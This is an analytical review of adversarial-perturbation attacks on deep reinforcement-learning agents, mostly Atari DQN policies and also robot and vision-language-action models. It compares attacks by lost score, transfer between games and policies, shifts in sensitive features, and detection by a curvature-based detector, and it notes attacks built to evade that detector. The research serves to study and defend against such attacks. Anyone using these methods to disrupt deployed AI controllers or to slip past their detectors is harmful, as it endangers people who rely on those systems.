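In Ms. Pac-Man, all three attacks changed nearly every action, but the agent lost 54% of its score under Carlini–Wagner, 76% under FGSM and 90% under PGD. An attack that stops at the nearest decision boundary may cause milder mistakes, as the analysis of DeepFool suggested.

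These scores don't establish a ranking, because the perturbations differ in size. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations were also evidently much larger than necessary. Their signal-to-noise ratios, between 10.65 and 24.15 decibels, correspond to a typical pixel change of 6% to 29% of the brightness range, which is easily visible.

### Do different games share the same weakness?

Korkmaz infers from the reuse and cross-game results that agents learn non-robust features and that different games share them. These features are input patterns that are useful to a policy but that a tiny change can easily alter. The inference is partly theoretical and partly experimental.

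The theory concerns a linear policy, which gives each action a the score w_a · s and takes the highest. Suppose that action b is a costly mistake in many states and never trails the best action by more than d. The attacker adds εw_b to the observation. This raises b's score by ε‖w_b‖². If the weight vectors are not too similar, it raises any other score by at most a fraction α of that, with α below 1. Choosing

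ε = 2d / ( (1 − α)‖w_b‖² )

improves b's position by at least 2d against every rival, so b wins in all of those states. A random vector of the same length is almost perpendicular to every weight vector when the observation contains many numbers. Its effect is smaller by a factor of about √n, or 168 for a standard Atari observation, so the agent's choices stay the same. The vector w_b is therefore a high-sensitivity direction.

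The proof is sound, but much of its result follows directly from assuming a linear policy. Such a policy has the same gradients in every state, so a direction that favours b in one state favours it in all of them. In a deep network the gradients change from state to state, and only an experiment can show whether one direction keeps working. The proof also covers only a single policy, so it does not relate the weights of an agent trained on Pong to those of an agent trained on CrazyClimber.

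The evidence for features shared across games therefore comes from the experiments. Elastic-net directions from another game had impacts between 0.312 and 0.993, far above noise. In half of the games, a direction from another game did at least as much harm as the game's own, and in JamesBond it did one and a half times as much. Transfer between RoadRunner and other games worked both ways.

However, Carlini–Wagner directions from another game had no more effect than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. The contrast in CrazyClimber is 0.993 versus 0.036. One attack may miss a weakness that another finds, so these failures don't disprove the claim, but they make it harder to treat the sensitivity as a property of the games because it depends so much on the attack used.

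The same pattern can also disrupt two agents that haven't learned the same feature. All the agents see frames processed in the same way, and the first layer of the standard network slides 8-by-8-pixel filters across them in steps of four pixels. A pattern that lines up with this grid might disrupt any network of that design, whatever game it learned.

Korkmaz tested four variants of Double DQN to rule out architecture as the explanation. A direction computed on one variant had an impact of 1.0 on all four, and directions computed on another game had impacts of 0.966 to 0.995. But the variants all use the same standard design for their image-processing layers and differ in their final layers and in how they sample past experience. The test also used only Pong, where nearly every attack in the six-game comparison reached the maximum impact.

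Narrow training data could produce the same pattern. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) reports that even small uniform noise substantially lowered the scores of ordinary Atari agents. The paper attributes this to the training frames, which never contain the noise, occlusion or lighting changes found in photographs. An agent trained on such frames may fail on many unfamiliar patterns. Korkmaz's control shows that unstructured noise of length L is harmless, but not whether an arbitrary structured pattern would also be harmless.

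An untrained network would be a good test of whether learned features explain the harm done by directions from another game. If directions computed on a network with random weights did as much harm, learned features could not be the reason. The feature correlation quotient, which measures the overlap between sensitive directions more directly, belongs in the comparison of features, and transfer to adversarially trained policies belongs in the discussion of defences.

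### Perturbations computed in advance

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker computes beforehand and adds to every observation. A reused direction from one state is a crude version. Tekgul and colleagues build a better one from many states:

1. The attacker records one episode and keeps the states in which the agent's preferences between actions vary most.
2. For each state, the attacker checks whether the current pattern already changes the action.
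3. If it doesn't, DeepFool finds the smallest addition that does. The attacker adds it and limits every value to ±ε.
4. The attacker repeats this until the pattern changes the action in 95% of the states or the search reaches its limit on passes.

One version uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in an observation, and another uses the same pattern for all four. Tekgul and colleagues also tested a simpler method that averages the loss gradient over many states and takes one FGSM step. These are average returns over ten episodes for DQN agents at ε = 0.01:

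| Attack | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| FGSM, computed for every state | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| Universal, DeepFool, one pattern per frame | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| Universal, DeepFool, same pattern on all frames | −19.8 | 4.0 |
| Universal, averaged gradient | −21.0 | 0.5 |

Across three games and three training algorithms, the DeepFool version with one pattern per frame cut the return by more than half whenever ε was at least 0.004. Random noise within the same limit had no significant effect.

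Per-state FGSM was usually slightly stronger than the DeepFool patterns, but the comparison favours FGSM because its perturbations were larger at the same ε. FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the limit, while the DeepFool search adds only enough to change the action. Rescaling all the perturbations to the same Euclidean length might change the ranking.

A universal perturbation is also much faster to apply. In Pong, adding it to an observation took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds to compute an FGSM perturbation. Preparing it beforehand took 36 seconds for separate patterns or 138 seconds for a common one. On simulated robots, the universal perturbation did more damage than FGSM to Walker2d at ε of 0.12 or more, and less to Humanoid.

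One pattern probably works so widely in part because the frames of an Atari game look alike. Tekgul and colleagues tried the averaged-gradient method on ImageNet photographs, which have little in common, and it fooled a classifier on at most 30% of them. The published figure for the DeepFool-based method is 78%. Similar frames could also explain much of the reuse within a game that Korkmaz found, though not transfer between games.

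Researchers still use fixed perturbations to test newer agents. *CIVA* (2026) includes one as a baseline attack on agents with a learned world model. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) optimises one over a surgical robot's whole training set, either to disrupt the robot or to steer it.

### Transfer between policies for the same task

Transfer within one task is easier to establish than transfer between games. In 2017, Huang and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations transfer between Atari policies, though somewhat less effectively when the training algorithm differs. All of their policies used the same network design and frame processing, so the result does not show whether transfer depends on learned features or on architecture.

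Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents using models that were not themselves reinforcement-learning agents. They assumed that the attacker could watch the target but could not play the game. One model learned to predict the target's next action, another its future reward, and a third the next frame. They had first trained the targets with random noise to make them robust to it, so that noise alone would not explain a drop in score.

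Perturbations computed on the action predictor worked about as well as those from a full substitute agent in all four games. The reward predictor needed larger perturbations. The frame predictor was generally the weakest, but in Breakout it roughly matched the others. The frame predictor's network, output and training objective all differ from the target's, so its success is decent evidence that models trained on the same game rely on some of the same visual patterns.

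In the same experiments, Inkawhich and colleagues tested whether momentum improves transfer between policies, as it does between image classifiers. The momentum attack transferred no better than a single gradient step. The researchers suggest that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute model, whose loss and training data differ from the target's. Shorter perturbations are unlikely to explain the momentum attack's result, because some of the tests fixed the Euclidean length.

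Robot policies show a similar mix of strong and weak transfer. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) used universal perturbations with ε = 0.0625 to attack policies that learn by copying demonstrations. The table covers perturbations computed on a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, and applied to other policies. Each cell gives the task success rate under random noise and then under the transferred perturbation.

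| Target policy | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, trained separately | 100% → 97% | 99% → 0% | 96% → 12% |
| Simple behaviour cloning | 100% → 93% | 72% → 1% | 64% → 4% |
| Recurrent network | 41% → 16% | 83% → 11% | 41% → 0% |
| Transformer | 100% → 100% | 93% → 50% | 68% → 22% |

Perturbations transferred well between policies on the two harder tasks but mostly poorly on the easy one, where the robot can succeed despite larger errors. Transfer was also uneven across policies. On the nut task, a perturbation computed on simple behaviour cloning lowered the diffusion policy's success only from 96% to 93%.

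Kalra and colleagues report that transferred attacks reduced success on the cube task by up to 88%. That figure matches the recurrent network's fall from 95% with no perturbation to 11%, but random noise alone reduced its success to 41%. Even this random control is too weak, because uniform noise between −ε and ε has only 58% of the Euclidean length of a perturbation that moves every pixel to the limit.

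All of these policies process images with a ResNet-18. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether transfer comes from shared visual features, similar architecture, similar losses or similar behaviour on the task. The cause is similarly uncertain in the Atari results.

### The missing comparisons

The best evidence on how momentum attacks affect return comes from Sun, Zheng and colleagues, who compared the Nesterov momentum attack with FGSM at the same L∞ budget. The Nesterov attack led to a lower average score in 12 of 13 combinations of game and agent and tied in the other. The median difference was about 3% of the clean score, but it reached 10% for an A2C agent in Seaquest (179 points under Nesterov and 356 under FGSM) and 11% in RoadRunner.

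Chance explains few of these gaps. Many are smaller than the standard deviation between episodes, but an average over 1,000 episodes is accurate to about a thirtieth of that deviation. The momentum attack's extra steps are a more serious problem for the comparison, because they probably account for most of its advantage.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen ran all four kinds of attack on the same Atari agents in 2023, but they measured how often a detector caught each one. Korkmaz's 2024 study also covers all four and compares the features the attacks reveal.

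Four attacks make six pairs, and only Carlini–Wagner and elastic net appear to have a published comparison of return at matched length. No independent group seems to have repeated it. These pairs have none:

- Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool
- Carlini–Wagner and momentum
- elastic net and DeepFool
- elastic net and momentum
- DeepFool and momentum

Korkmaz's rescaling would work for all of these attacks. An experimenter would compute each attack's perturbation in the same states, rescale it to the same length, and record the resulting return and actions. Running this in games other than Pong, with shuffled copies of the perturbations as controls, would show whether the choice of attack matters when the perturbations are equally long.

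## How the attacks compare in the features a policy is sensitive to

The drop in return measures how much an attack harms the policy, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the policy was reacting to when it went wrong. Korkmaz (2024) examined these sensitivities for all four kinds of attack on the same Atari agents. The method summarizes a policy's sensitivity over many observations as a single direction in pixel space, then measures how much that direction changes under attack.

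### From many gradients to one direction

For an observation s with preferred action a*, Korkmaz defines the most sensitive direction as the unit vector w that maximises

max_a Q(s + εw, a) − Q(s + εw, a*)

This is how far, at the shifted observation, the best action scores above the action that was best at s. It stays at zero until the best action changes, so it has no useful gradient at s, and Korkmaz replaces it with FGSM's loss, −log p(a*).

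The remaining steps are a form of principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the direction in which a set of vectors is most spread out:

1. The agent plays ten episodes, and Korkmaz collects the observations in a set S.
2. At each observation sᵢ, Korkmaz computes gᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. The outer product gᵢgᵢᵀ is a matrix that holds the product of every pair of entries in gᵢ. Korkmaz averages these matrices over all n observations: L(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ
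4. The main sensitive direction, G, is the eigenvector of L(S) with the largest eigenvalue.

For any unit vector z, the number zᵀL(S)z is the average squared slope of the loss along z. G is the direction in which this average is largest. It has one entry per input, so it can be displayed as an image.

Suppose there are only two observations, with gradients (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their outer products average to the matrix diag(4, 1), so G is (1, 0), with an average squared slope of 4. Averaging the gradients themselves would give (0, 1), because the first entries cancel, and would miss the input that matters most for both observations.

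The gradient of this loss shrinks as the policy becomes confident, roughly in proportion to 1 − p(a*), and G weights each observation by the square of its gradient's length. Other things being equal, an observation where the preferred action has a probability of 0.5 has a gradient 50 times as long as one where the probability is 0.99, so it gets 2,500 times the weight. G therefore mostly reflects the moments when the policy is undecided.

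### The feature correlation quotient

To compare two sets of observations, S and S′, Korkmaz takes the main direction of each, G and G′, and asks how much of the sensitivity in S the direction G′ captures:

Λ(S′, S) = G′ᵀL(S)G′ / GᵀL(S)G

The denominator is the largest value the numerator can take, and neither can be negative, so Λ lies between 0 and 1. With L(S) = diag(4, 1), the denominator is 4. A direction 60 degrees away from G is (0.5, 0.866), which gives

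Λ = (4 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75) / 4 = 0.4375

A direction perpendicular to G gives Λ = 0.25, so an attack could replace the main direction with a completely different one without bringing Λ close to zero.

The exact minimum of Λ is the smallest eigenvalue divided by the largest. With 28,224 inputs, an Atari policy probably has many directions that hardly affect it, so this minimum may be close to zero. But the directions that emerge under attack are unlikely to be arbitrary. A Λ of 0.3 could mean that the new direction partly overlaps with the old one, or that the two are perpendicular and the new one already had some influence on clean observations. The eigenvalues would help distinguish these cases, but Korkmaz does not report them.

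Swapping the two sets can also change Λ. Suppose L(S) is diag(4, 1) and L(S′) is diag(1, 1.1). Then Λ(S′, S) is 0.25, while Λ(S, S′) is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The top direction from S still matters almost as much in S′ as the new top direction. Korkmaz gives only Λ(S′, S), with the clean observations as S, and concludes that attacks bring out new non-robust features or highlight existing ones. Reporting Λ in both orders would show whether the policy is still sensitive to its original directions under attack.

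### The four attacks in four games

All the agents use Double DQN and the same network design. Korkmaz collected clean observations for S, reran the agent without an attack to see how much Λ varies by itself, and then ran it under each attack. Each percentage is a value divided by the clean rerun's value for the same game.

| Game | Clean rerun | Carlini–Wagner | Nesterov momentum | DeepFool | Elastic net |
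|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.992 | 0.950 (96%) | 0.787 (79%) | 0.687 (69%) | 0.726 (73%) |
| BankHeist | 0.836 | 0.284 (34%) | 0.341 (41%) | 0.175 (21%) | 0.309 (37%) |
| RoadRunner | 0.765 | 0.162 (21%) | 0.383 (50%) | 0.535 (70%) | 0.525 (69%) |
| Pong | 0.493 | 0.041 (8%) | 0.344 (70%) | 0.328 (66%) | 0.105 (21%) |

Even without an attack, how closely two runs of the same policy agree depends on the game. In Freeway, the two runs give almost the same direction, but in Pong the second run's direction captures only half as much sensitivity as the first run's. A few observations with very large gradients may dominate each Pong run, and these may differ from run to run. The drop is too large to come from two nearly equally important directions swapping order. For example, with L(S) = diag(4, 3.9), even a perpendicular direction scores 0.975. Dividing by the baseline makes the games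 roughly comparable, but it cannot remove the variation between runs.

The Carlini–Wagner attack changes the main direction least in Freeway, where Λ is 96% of its baseline value, and most in RoadRunner and Pong, where it is 21% and 8%. DeepFool shows nearly the reverse pattern. It has the lowest Λ in Freeway and BankHeist and the highest in RoadRunner. Averaged over the four games, Λ is 60% of baseline under Nesterov momentum, 57% under DeepFool, 50% under elastic net and 40% under Carlini–Wagner. The rankings vary so much between games that adding a fifth could easily change this order.

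Korkmaz remarks that the features under Nesterov momentum look most like those of the clean observations. The remark accompanies images from Pong and BankHeist that omit DeepFool, and the measurements support it in both games. In Pong, though, Nesterov momentum leads DeepFool by only 0.017, less than the published uncertainty of either value. The remark does not hold in Freeway, where Nesterov momentum comes second, well behind Carlini–Wagner, or in RoadRunner, where it comes third.

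Carlini–Wagner's result in Freeway may simply reflect failed searches. The search may fail at Korkmaz's high κ, and common implementations then return the original image. If that happened often in Freeway, many of the "attacked" observations were clean, and Λ would stay close to its baseline. Publishing how often each attack changed the action in these runs would show whether this happened.

Λ also predicts lost return poorly. In the shared-features experiments on RoadRunner, fresh Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net perturbations of equal length had similar impacts. In this study, Λ under the same two attacks is 21% and 69% of its baseline, respectively. The comparison is loose because the two studies use different perturbation sizes, but attacks that do about the same harm can evidently produce very different sensitivity patterns.

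### Ordinary image changes

Korkmaz ran the same analysis with image changes that involve no attack on the network. The baseline is the clean rerun, as before.

| Game | Brightness and contrast | JPEG compression | Rotation | Perspective | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.868 (87%) | 0.906 (91%) | 0.138 (14%) | 0.301 (30%) | 0.266 (27%) |
| BankHeist | 0.310 (37%) | 0.388 (46%) | 0.295 (35%) | 0.172 (21%) | 0.095 (11%) |
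| RoadRunner | 0.437 (57%) | 0.244 (32%) | 0.335 (44%) | 0.331 (43%) | 0.250 (33%) |
| Pong | 0.168 (34%) | 0.493 (100%) | 0.136 (28%) | 0.428 (87%) | 0.085 (17%) |

In Freeway, rotation, blur and perspective change each lower Λ far more than any of the four attacks. Blur lowers Λ most in BankHeist, while the Carlini–Wagner attack has the largest effect in RoadRunner and Pong. A large fall in Λ is therefore not enough to identify a perturbation as adversarial.

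Λ exaggerates how much rotation and perspective change the features a policy is sensitive to, because it compares sensitivity pixel by pixel. If a policy reacts to a car's front edge and rotating the image moves that edge by several pixels, the policy may react to it exactly as before, but its gradient now falls on different pixels. Λ drops even though the feature is the same. Rotating the new gradient direction back before comparing it would correct for this. Blur doesn't move objects, so its effect on Λ is harder to explain this way.

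The Pong value for compression matches the baseline to four decimal places, although the published uncertainties are hundreds of times larger than a difference in the fourth decimal place. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error. Korkmaz supports the result with images in which the main direction highlights the area where the agent's paddle moves, both with and without compression. The signs are reversed in the compressed version, but this doesn't matter because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary.

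### Other reasons for Λ to fall

Korkmaz attributes the extra fall under attack to changes in the non-robust features. But the runs also differ in the situations the agent sees, because an attacked agent takes different actions. In the shared-features study, a reused elastic-net direction led agents into different situations in Pong and BankHeist but hardly at all in RoadRunner. Elastic net leaves 21% of the baseline Λ in Pong, 37% in BankHeist and 69% in RoadRunner. This pattern is consistent with much of the fall coming from the situations the agent met, though three games are weak evidence.

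A change of preferred action can also lower Λ, even if the network responds to every pixel exactly as before. The toy policy is linear, so the gradients of its Q-values never change. With one observation in each set, Λ is the squared cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients. At the clean observation, where the policy prefers A, the gradient is (−2.09, 0.32). These are the results just beyond the two boundaries:

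| New preferred action | Perturbation | New loss gradient | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (−0.06, 0) | (2.66, 0.32) | 0.93 |
| B | (−0.06, 0.08) | (−0.33, −0.67) | 0.09 |

The loss is defined relative to the policy's current choice, which is different after each perturbation. Moving from A to C nearly reverses the gradient, but this barely affects Λ because the slopes are squared. Λ falls sharply when the choice moves from A to B, because the gradient turns through a large angle. On a real policy, two attacks could therefore get very different values of Λ just because they cause different wrong actions.

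The perturbations also differ in size, and the Nesterov attack's small budget alone could explain why it often leaves Λ closer to its baseline.

A better experiment would let the agent act only on clean observations. At each one, the experimenter would compute all four perturbations, rescale them to the same length, and record the gradients at the perturbed observations. Using a* from the clean observation in every loss would remove the effect of changing actions. Random noise of the same length would serve as a control. The experimenter could also replay the situations from an attacked episode without the perturbations, to show how much of the fall comes from the agent's new course.

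Even then, G would only be a candidate for a non-robust feature, because a steep gradient doesn't show that the pattern is useful to the policy. Korkmaz's shared-features study added its directions to the observations and measured the score. The 2024 study doesn't do this with G, although it would take very little computation.

### Changes in hidden layers

Λ uses gradients with respect to the pixels. It doesn't measure how an attack changes the network's hidden activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute. Atari Q-networks usually consist of linear pieces joined at sharp bends, so the gradients and activations can change by very different amounts. Within one piece, changing the pixels changes the activations but not the gradients of the Q-values. At a bend, those gradients can jump while the activations barely change.

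The most direct evidence on hidden activations comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations in PPO agents playing six Atari games and reduced them to 50 numbers per observation. For each action, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the activations from clean observations that led the agent to choose it. They flagged any new observation whose activations were too far from all the distributions. A robust version fits each distribution only to the most tightly clustered observations.

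The attack was FGSM aimed at the least likely action. Half of the test observations were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the accuracies in the five games where they tested ε = 0.001:

| Game | FGSM, standard fit | FGSM, robust fit | Noise level | Noise, standard fit | Noise, robust fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88.3% | 90.8% | 0.02 | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Asterix | 88.3% | 93.8% | 0.15 | 50.3% | 84.9% |
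| Space Invaders | 94.4% | 95.5% | 0.02 | 50.9% | 72.9% |
| Fishing Derby | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.2 | 50.4% | 90.1% |
| Tutankham | 92.5% | 94.7% | 0.04 | 49.9% | 79.8% |

The noise level is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise. If it uses the same pixel scale as ε, even the weakest noise was about 20 times as long as the FGSM perturbation, yet it was much harder to distinguish from clean input.

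Any attack that changes the action has to change the last hidden layer, because the action scores come directly from it. Surprisingly, most observations perturbed by FGSM produced activations unlike those for any action. If FGSM had merely made an observation resemble a normal one that calls for another action, its activations would have been close to that action's distribution, and the test would have missed it.

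How much more FGSM stands out than noise depends partly on how the distributions are fitted. With the robust fit, FGSM still stood out more than noise in all five games, but by a smaller margin than with the standard fit. The standard fit evidently made the distributions too wide, since even entire frames from another game often passed as normal. When the Breakout agent was shown Asterix frames, detection accuracy was 50.4% with the standard fit and 90.6% with the robust fit.

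Other kinds of interference also leave unusual activations. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the attacker trained an opponent that defeated simulated wrestlers and footballers by moving in ways that disrupted their behaviour. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 128 hidden activations of the losing agent from games against a normal opponent. Under this model, the adversarial opponent produced the least likely activations, although an opponent that moved at random came close. The attacker influenced the agent's observations through the opponent's movements, without altering them directly.

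In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) found distinct activation patterns in a Breakout agent when a hidden trigger appeared on the screen. The attacker had tampered with the agent's training, so the result is weaker evidence about an untampered policy.

None of this distinguishes the Carlini–Wagner, elastic-net, DeepFool and momentum attacks from one another, but a method used on image classifiers might. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) compares clean and attacked images layer by layer, using two-dimensional maps of the activations. In one network, the two groups largely overlapped at an intermediate layer, began to separate in the next, and hardly overlapped in the last. The same comparison on a policy could show whether a sparse elastic-net perturbation and a diffuse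 Carlini–Wagner one disturb the same layers, or whether their effects converge only near the output.

### Does a larger internal change do more harm?

An attacker can also maximise the change in hidden activations directly. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested this on four world-model agents from the Dreamer family, which keep a running internal estimate of the state of their surroundings. Their latent drift attack pushes this estimate as far as possible from its clean value:

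maximise ‖z − z_clean‖₂² + ‖h − h_clean‖₂²

Here h is the agent's memory and z is its uncertain estimate of the current situation. Zhang, Tan and colleagues compared the latent drift attack with four others on 20 simulated control tasks. Latent drift was the most harmful in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. An attack that lowered the agent's own estimate of its future reward was the most harmful in 32, and one that made the agent's choice of action more random was in 28.

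This suggests that the direction of a hidden change matters more than its size, much as the largest change in a robot controller's action is often not the most damaging one. The test is a little unfair to latent drift, though, because the ranking averages single-step and ten-step attacks. A single step from the clean observation has no gradient to follow unless random sampling inside the agent produces a difference. The action difference attack on robot controllers has the same limitation.

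Memory is another problem for Λ. If an agent has memory, a perturbation can affect its decisions after the observation has returned to normal, and the gradient with respect to the current image doesn't capture this effect. Attacks on the first half of an episode generally did more harm than attacks on the second half, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute to corrupted memory. But a robot that lost its balance early would also do worse with its memory intact, so the comparison doesn't show that memory is the cause.

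### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Zhang, Tan and colleagues made these maps for the same four Dreamer agents by covering one small area of the image at a time and measuring how much the chosen action changed. The task was to reach a target with a two-jointed arm, and the attacks used ten steps with ε = 0.06. Under attack, the share of saliency on the target fell for every agent, by 24% to 40% of its clean value.

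The attack's objective made little difference. The target's share averaged 3.4% on the clean image and between 2.2% and 2.4% under each of the five attacks. These figures come from a single frame of one task, without a random-noise control. The centre of the saliency map moved away from the target in two agents and towards it in the other two. The data support at most a small loss of focus on the target.

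An earlier, simpler map shows how scattered an ordinary Atari policy's sensitivities can be. Korkmaz in 2021 set each pixel to zero in turn and recorded how much the resulting change of action would lower the Q-value. The ordinarily trained policy was most sensitive to pixels in a part of the screen that the player cannot reach in RoadRunner, and to pixels where the agent moves in Freeway. The published ratios of L1 to L2 norm suggest that sensitivity was spread as widely as if it were equal across about 16% of the pixels in RoadRunner and 41% in Freeway, and zero elsewhere.

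A second map from the same study, based on the cross-entropy between the action probabilities before and after the change, is almost perfectly uniform. This is probably an artefact, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the original probabilities, which is the same for every pixel and can be much larger than the tiny effect of changing one pixel. Subtracting that entropy would leave only the part that depends on the pixel.

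Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims drawn from three types of saliency map by altering Atari scenes and checking whether the agents behaved as the claims implied. They concluded that the maps are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The same caution applies to using images of G to infer what an agent is looking at.

In vision-language-action models, attention weights show how strongly each word draws on each part of the image. Tae and Lee measured the attention from the word "bowl" while π0 tried to pick up a bowl. The area covered by their patch received 1.7% of that attention on the clean image and 28% to 33% with the patch in place. An even spread would have given it 3.5%. The measurements cover only the first three steps of a failed attempt at a single task.

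In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, an optimised patch drew OpenVLA's attention away from the robot arm and nearby objects in both the first and last layers. A patch of random noise left attention largely unchanged, which suggests that the optimised patch did not shift attention just by being conspicuous. The optimised patch was designed to disrupt the match between image features and words, so a shift in attention is close to its intended effect. The shift in π0 is more informative because Tae and Lee optimised their patch to change the robot's movements, without including attention in the objective.

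## Curvature traces and how easily each attack is detected

A defender who can't stop an attacker from altering observations can still try to detect the altered ones. FGSM left unusual patterns in a policy's hidden activations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen instead examined the curvature of the policy's loss around an observation, and tested their detector on all four kinds of attack.

### How the detector works

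The detector uses FGSM's loss, J(s) = −log p(a*), where a* is the action the policy prefers at the observation s it receives. It takes a small step based on the gradient:

η = ε · sign(∇J(s)) / ‖∇J(s)‖₂

Here ε is a setting of the detector, not the attacker's budget. The detector then subtracts the loss that a linear approximation predicts after the step from the actual loss, keeping a* fixed:

D(s) = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + ∇J(s)·η ]

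D is zero if the loss is linear along the step, negative if it curves downwards and positive if it curves upwards. For a standard Atari observation, finding the most negative curvature in any direction would need the eigenvalues of a matrix with about 800 million entries, whereas testing one direction takes one gradient calculation and two evaluations of the policy.

To calibrate the detector, the defender records the mean and standard deviation of D over a run without attacks. An observation triggers an alarm if its D is more than t standard deviations from the mean, and the defender picks t to get the desired false-alarm rate. Suppose D averages −0.10 on clean observations, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and t is 3. The detector accepts values between −0.16 and −0.04. If the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.30 and the actual loss is 0.18, D is −0.12, which is within this range.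 An actual loss of 0.29 would make D −0.01 and trigger an alarm. The defender needs no examples of attacks and doesn't have to retrain the policy.

### Why a perturbed observation should curve differently

Suppose an attacker wants the policy to take action b and looks for a nearby observation s′ that minimises

−log p(b | s′) + (ρ/2)‖s′ − s‖₂²

where ρ sets the penalty on distance. If the attack succeeds, b becomes the preferred action, so the first term is the loss J that the detector computes at s′. At a local minimum, no small step v can lower the total. The gradients of the two terms also cancel there, and substituting this into the inequality gives

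J(s′ + v) − [ J(s′) + ∇J(s′)·v ] ≥ −(ρ/2)‖v‖₂²

The left side is D for the step v, so D can't be strongly negative at such a point unless ρ is large. If the loss curved sharply downwards, the attacker could lower the total by moving further, and s′ would not be a minimum.

No such limit applies to clean observations, because training adjusts the network's weights and never moves an observation to a minimum. The argument allows but doesn't require strongly negative values there. In the experiments, D was generally negative on clean observations and higher on perturbed ones.

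Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen state the limit for second derivatives, but that form is of little use for a typical Atari network, because the loss −log p(a*) never curves downwards within any of the network's linear pieces, whether or not the observation is clean. Negative values of D must therefore come from steps that cross the bends between pieces. The inequality above also covers these steps, provided they don't reach a point where the attacker's total is lower.

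The argument also assumes that the attacker has found a local minimum of this objective, which Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge is false in practice. FGSM, the momentum attacks and DeepFool don't minimise an objective like this at all. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen reply that keeping the perturbation small has a similar effect to penalising its length. The argument is therefore a reasonable motivation for the detector, but it doesn't prove that the detector will catch these attacks.

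### Detection rates

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested Double DQN agents in seven Atari games, with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. These are the percentages of attacked observations that the curvature detector caught:

| Attack | RiverRaid | RoadRunner | Alien | Seaquest | Boxing | Pong | Robotank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
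| MI-FGSM | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Nesterov momentum | 99.5 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 95.2 | 86.5 | 100 | 95.4 | 96.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.0 | 98.8 | 94.5 | 72.3 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 85.5 |
| Elastic net | 77.7 | 94.3 | 87.5 | 68.7 | 77.0 | 73.6 | 81.5 | 80.0 |

The order was fairly stable across games. Elastic net was the hardest to detect in every game except Robotank, where Carlini–Wagner was. DeepFool usually came between those two and the momentum attacks, although in Boxing the detector caught it more often than it caught either momentum attack.

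The study included two simpler detectors. One adds a small random perturbation and measures how much the loss changes. The other, which Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann developed for image classifiers in 2019, measures how noise changes the odds between classes. The table gives each detector's average over the seven games, with the lowest and highest game in brackets:

| Attack | Curvature | Random step | Odds under noise |
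|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8% (99.4–100) | 77.1% (41.3–99.0) | 61.9% (26.4–91.1) |
| MI-FGSM | 98.3% (91.0–100) | 81.5% (47.0–99.1) | 68.5% (49.9–92.9) |
| Nesterov momentum | 96.4% (86.5–100) | 80.5% (57.4–99.7) | 71.2% (51.7–92.5) |
| DeepFool | 92.9% (86.0–99.6) | 77.0% (26.8–93.6) | 43.5% (23.4–61.1) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 85.5% (71.3–98.8) | 54.9% (11.9–78.5) | 3.6% (0.4–11.8) |
| Elastic net | 80.0% (68.7–94.3) | 50.3% (21.2–74.3) | 10.1% (1.4–21.0) |

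The curvature detector had the highest detection rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of attack and game. The random-step detector beat it only on Nesterov momentum in Alien and Seaquest.

Carlini–Wagner and elastic net were on average the hardest attacks to detect for all three detectors, but which was harder depended on the detector. Carlini–Wagner evaded the odds detector more often than elastic net did in all seven games. In Seaquest, that detector flagged 0.4% of Carlini–Wagner observations, less than its false-alarm rate on clean observations.

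Attacks designed with the curvature detector in mind lowered its detection rates to between 38.1% and 84.9%.

### What could explain the order

The curvature argument fits Carlini–Wagner and elastic net best, because both minimise a loss plus a penalty on perturbation size. But the detector caught these two least often, possibly because the limit on D depends on how heavily the attacker penalises perturbation size. If the Carlini–Wagner margin loss stands in for J, dividing the objective by its constant c gives ρ = 2/c. The limit is then −0.1‖v‖² at c = 10 and −10‖v‖² at c = 0.1. An attacker who searches for the smallest c that works gets the loosest limit, so the perturbed observation can keep more of the negative curvature of a clean one.

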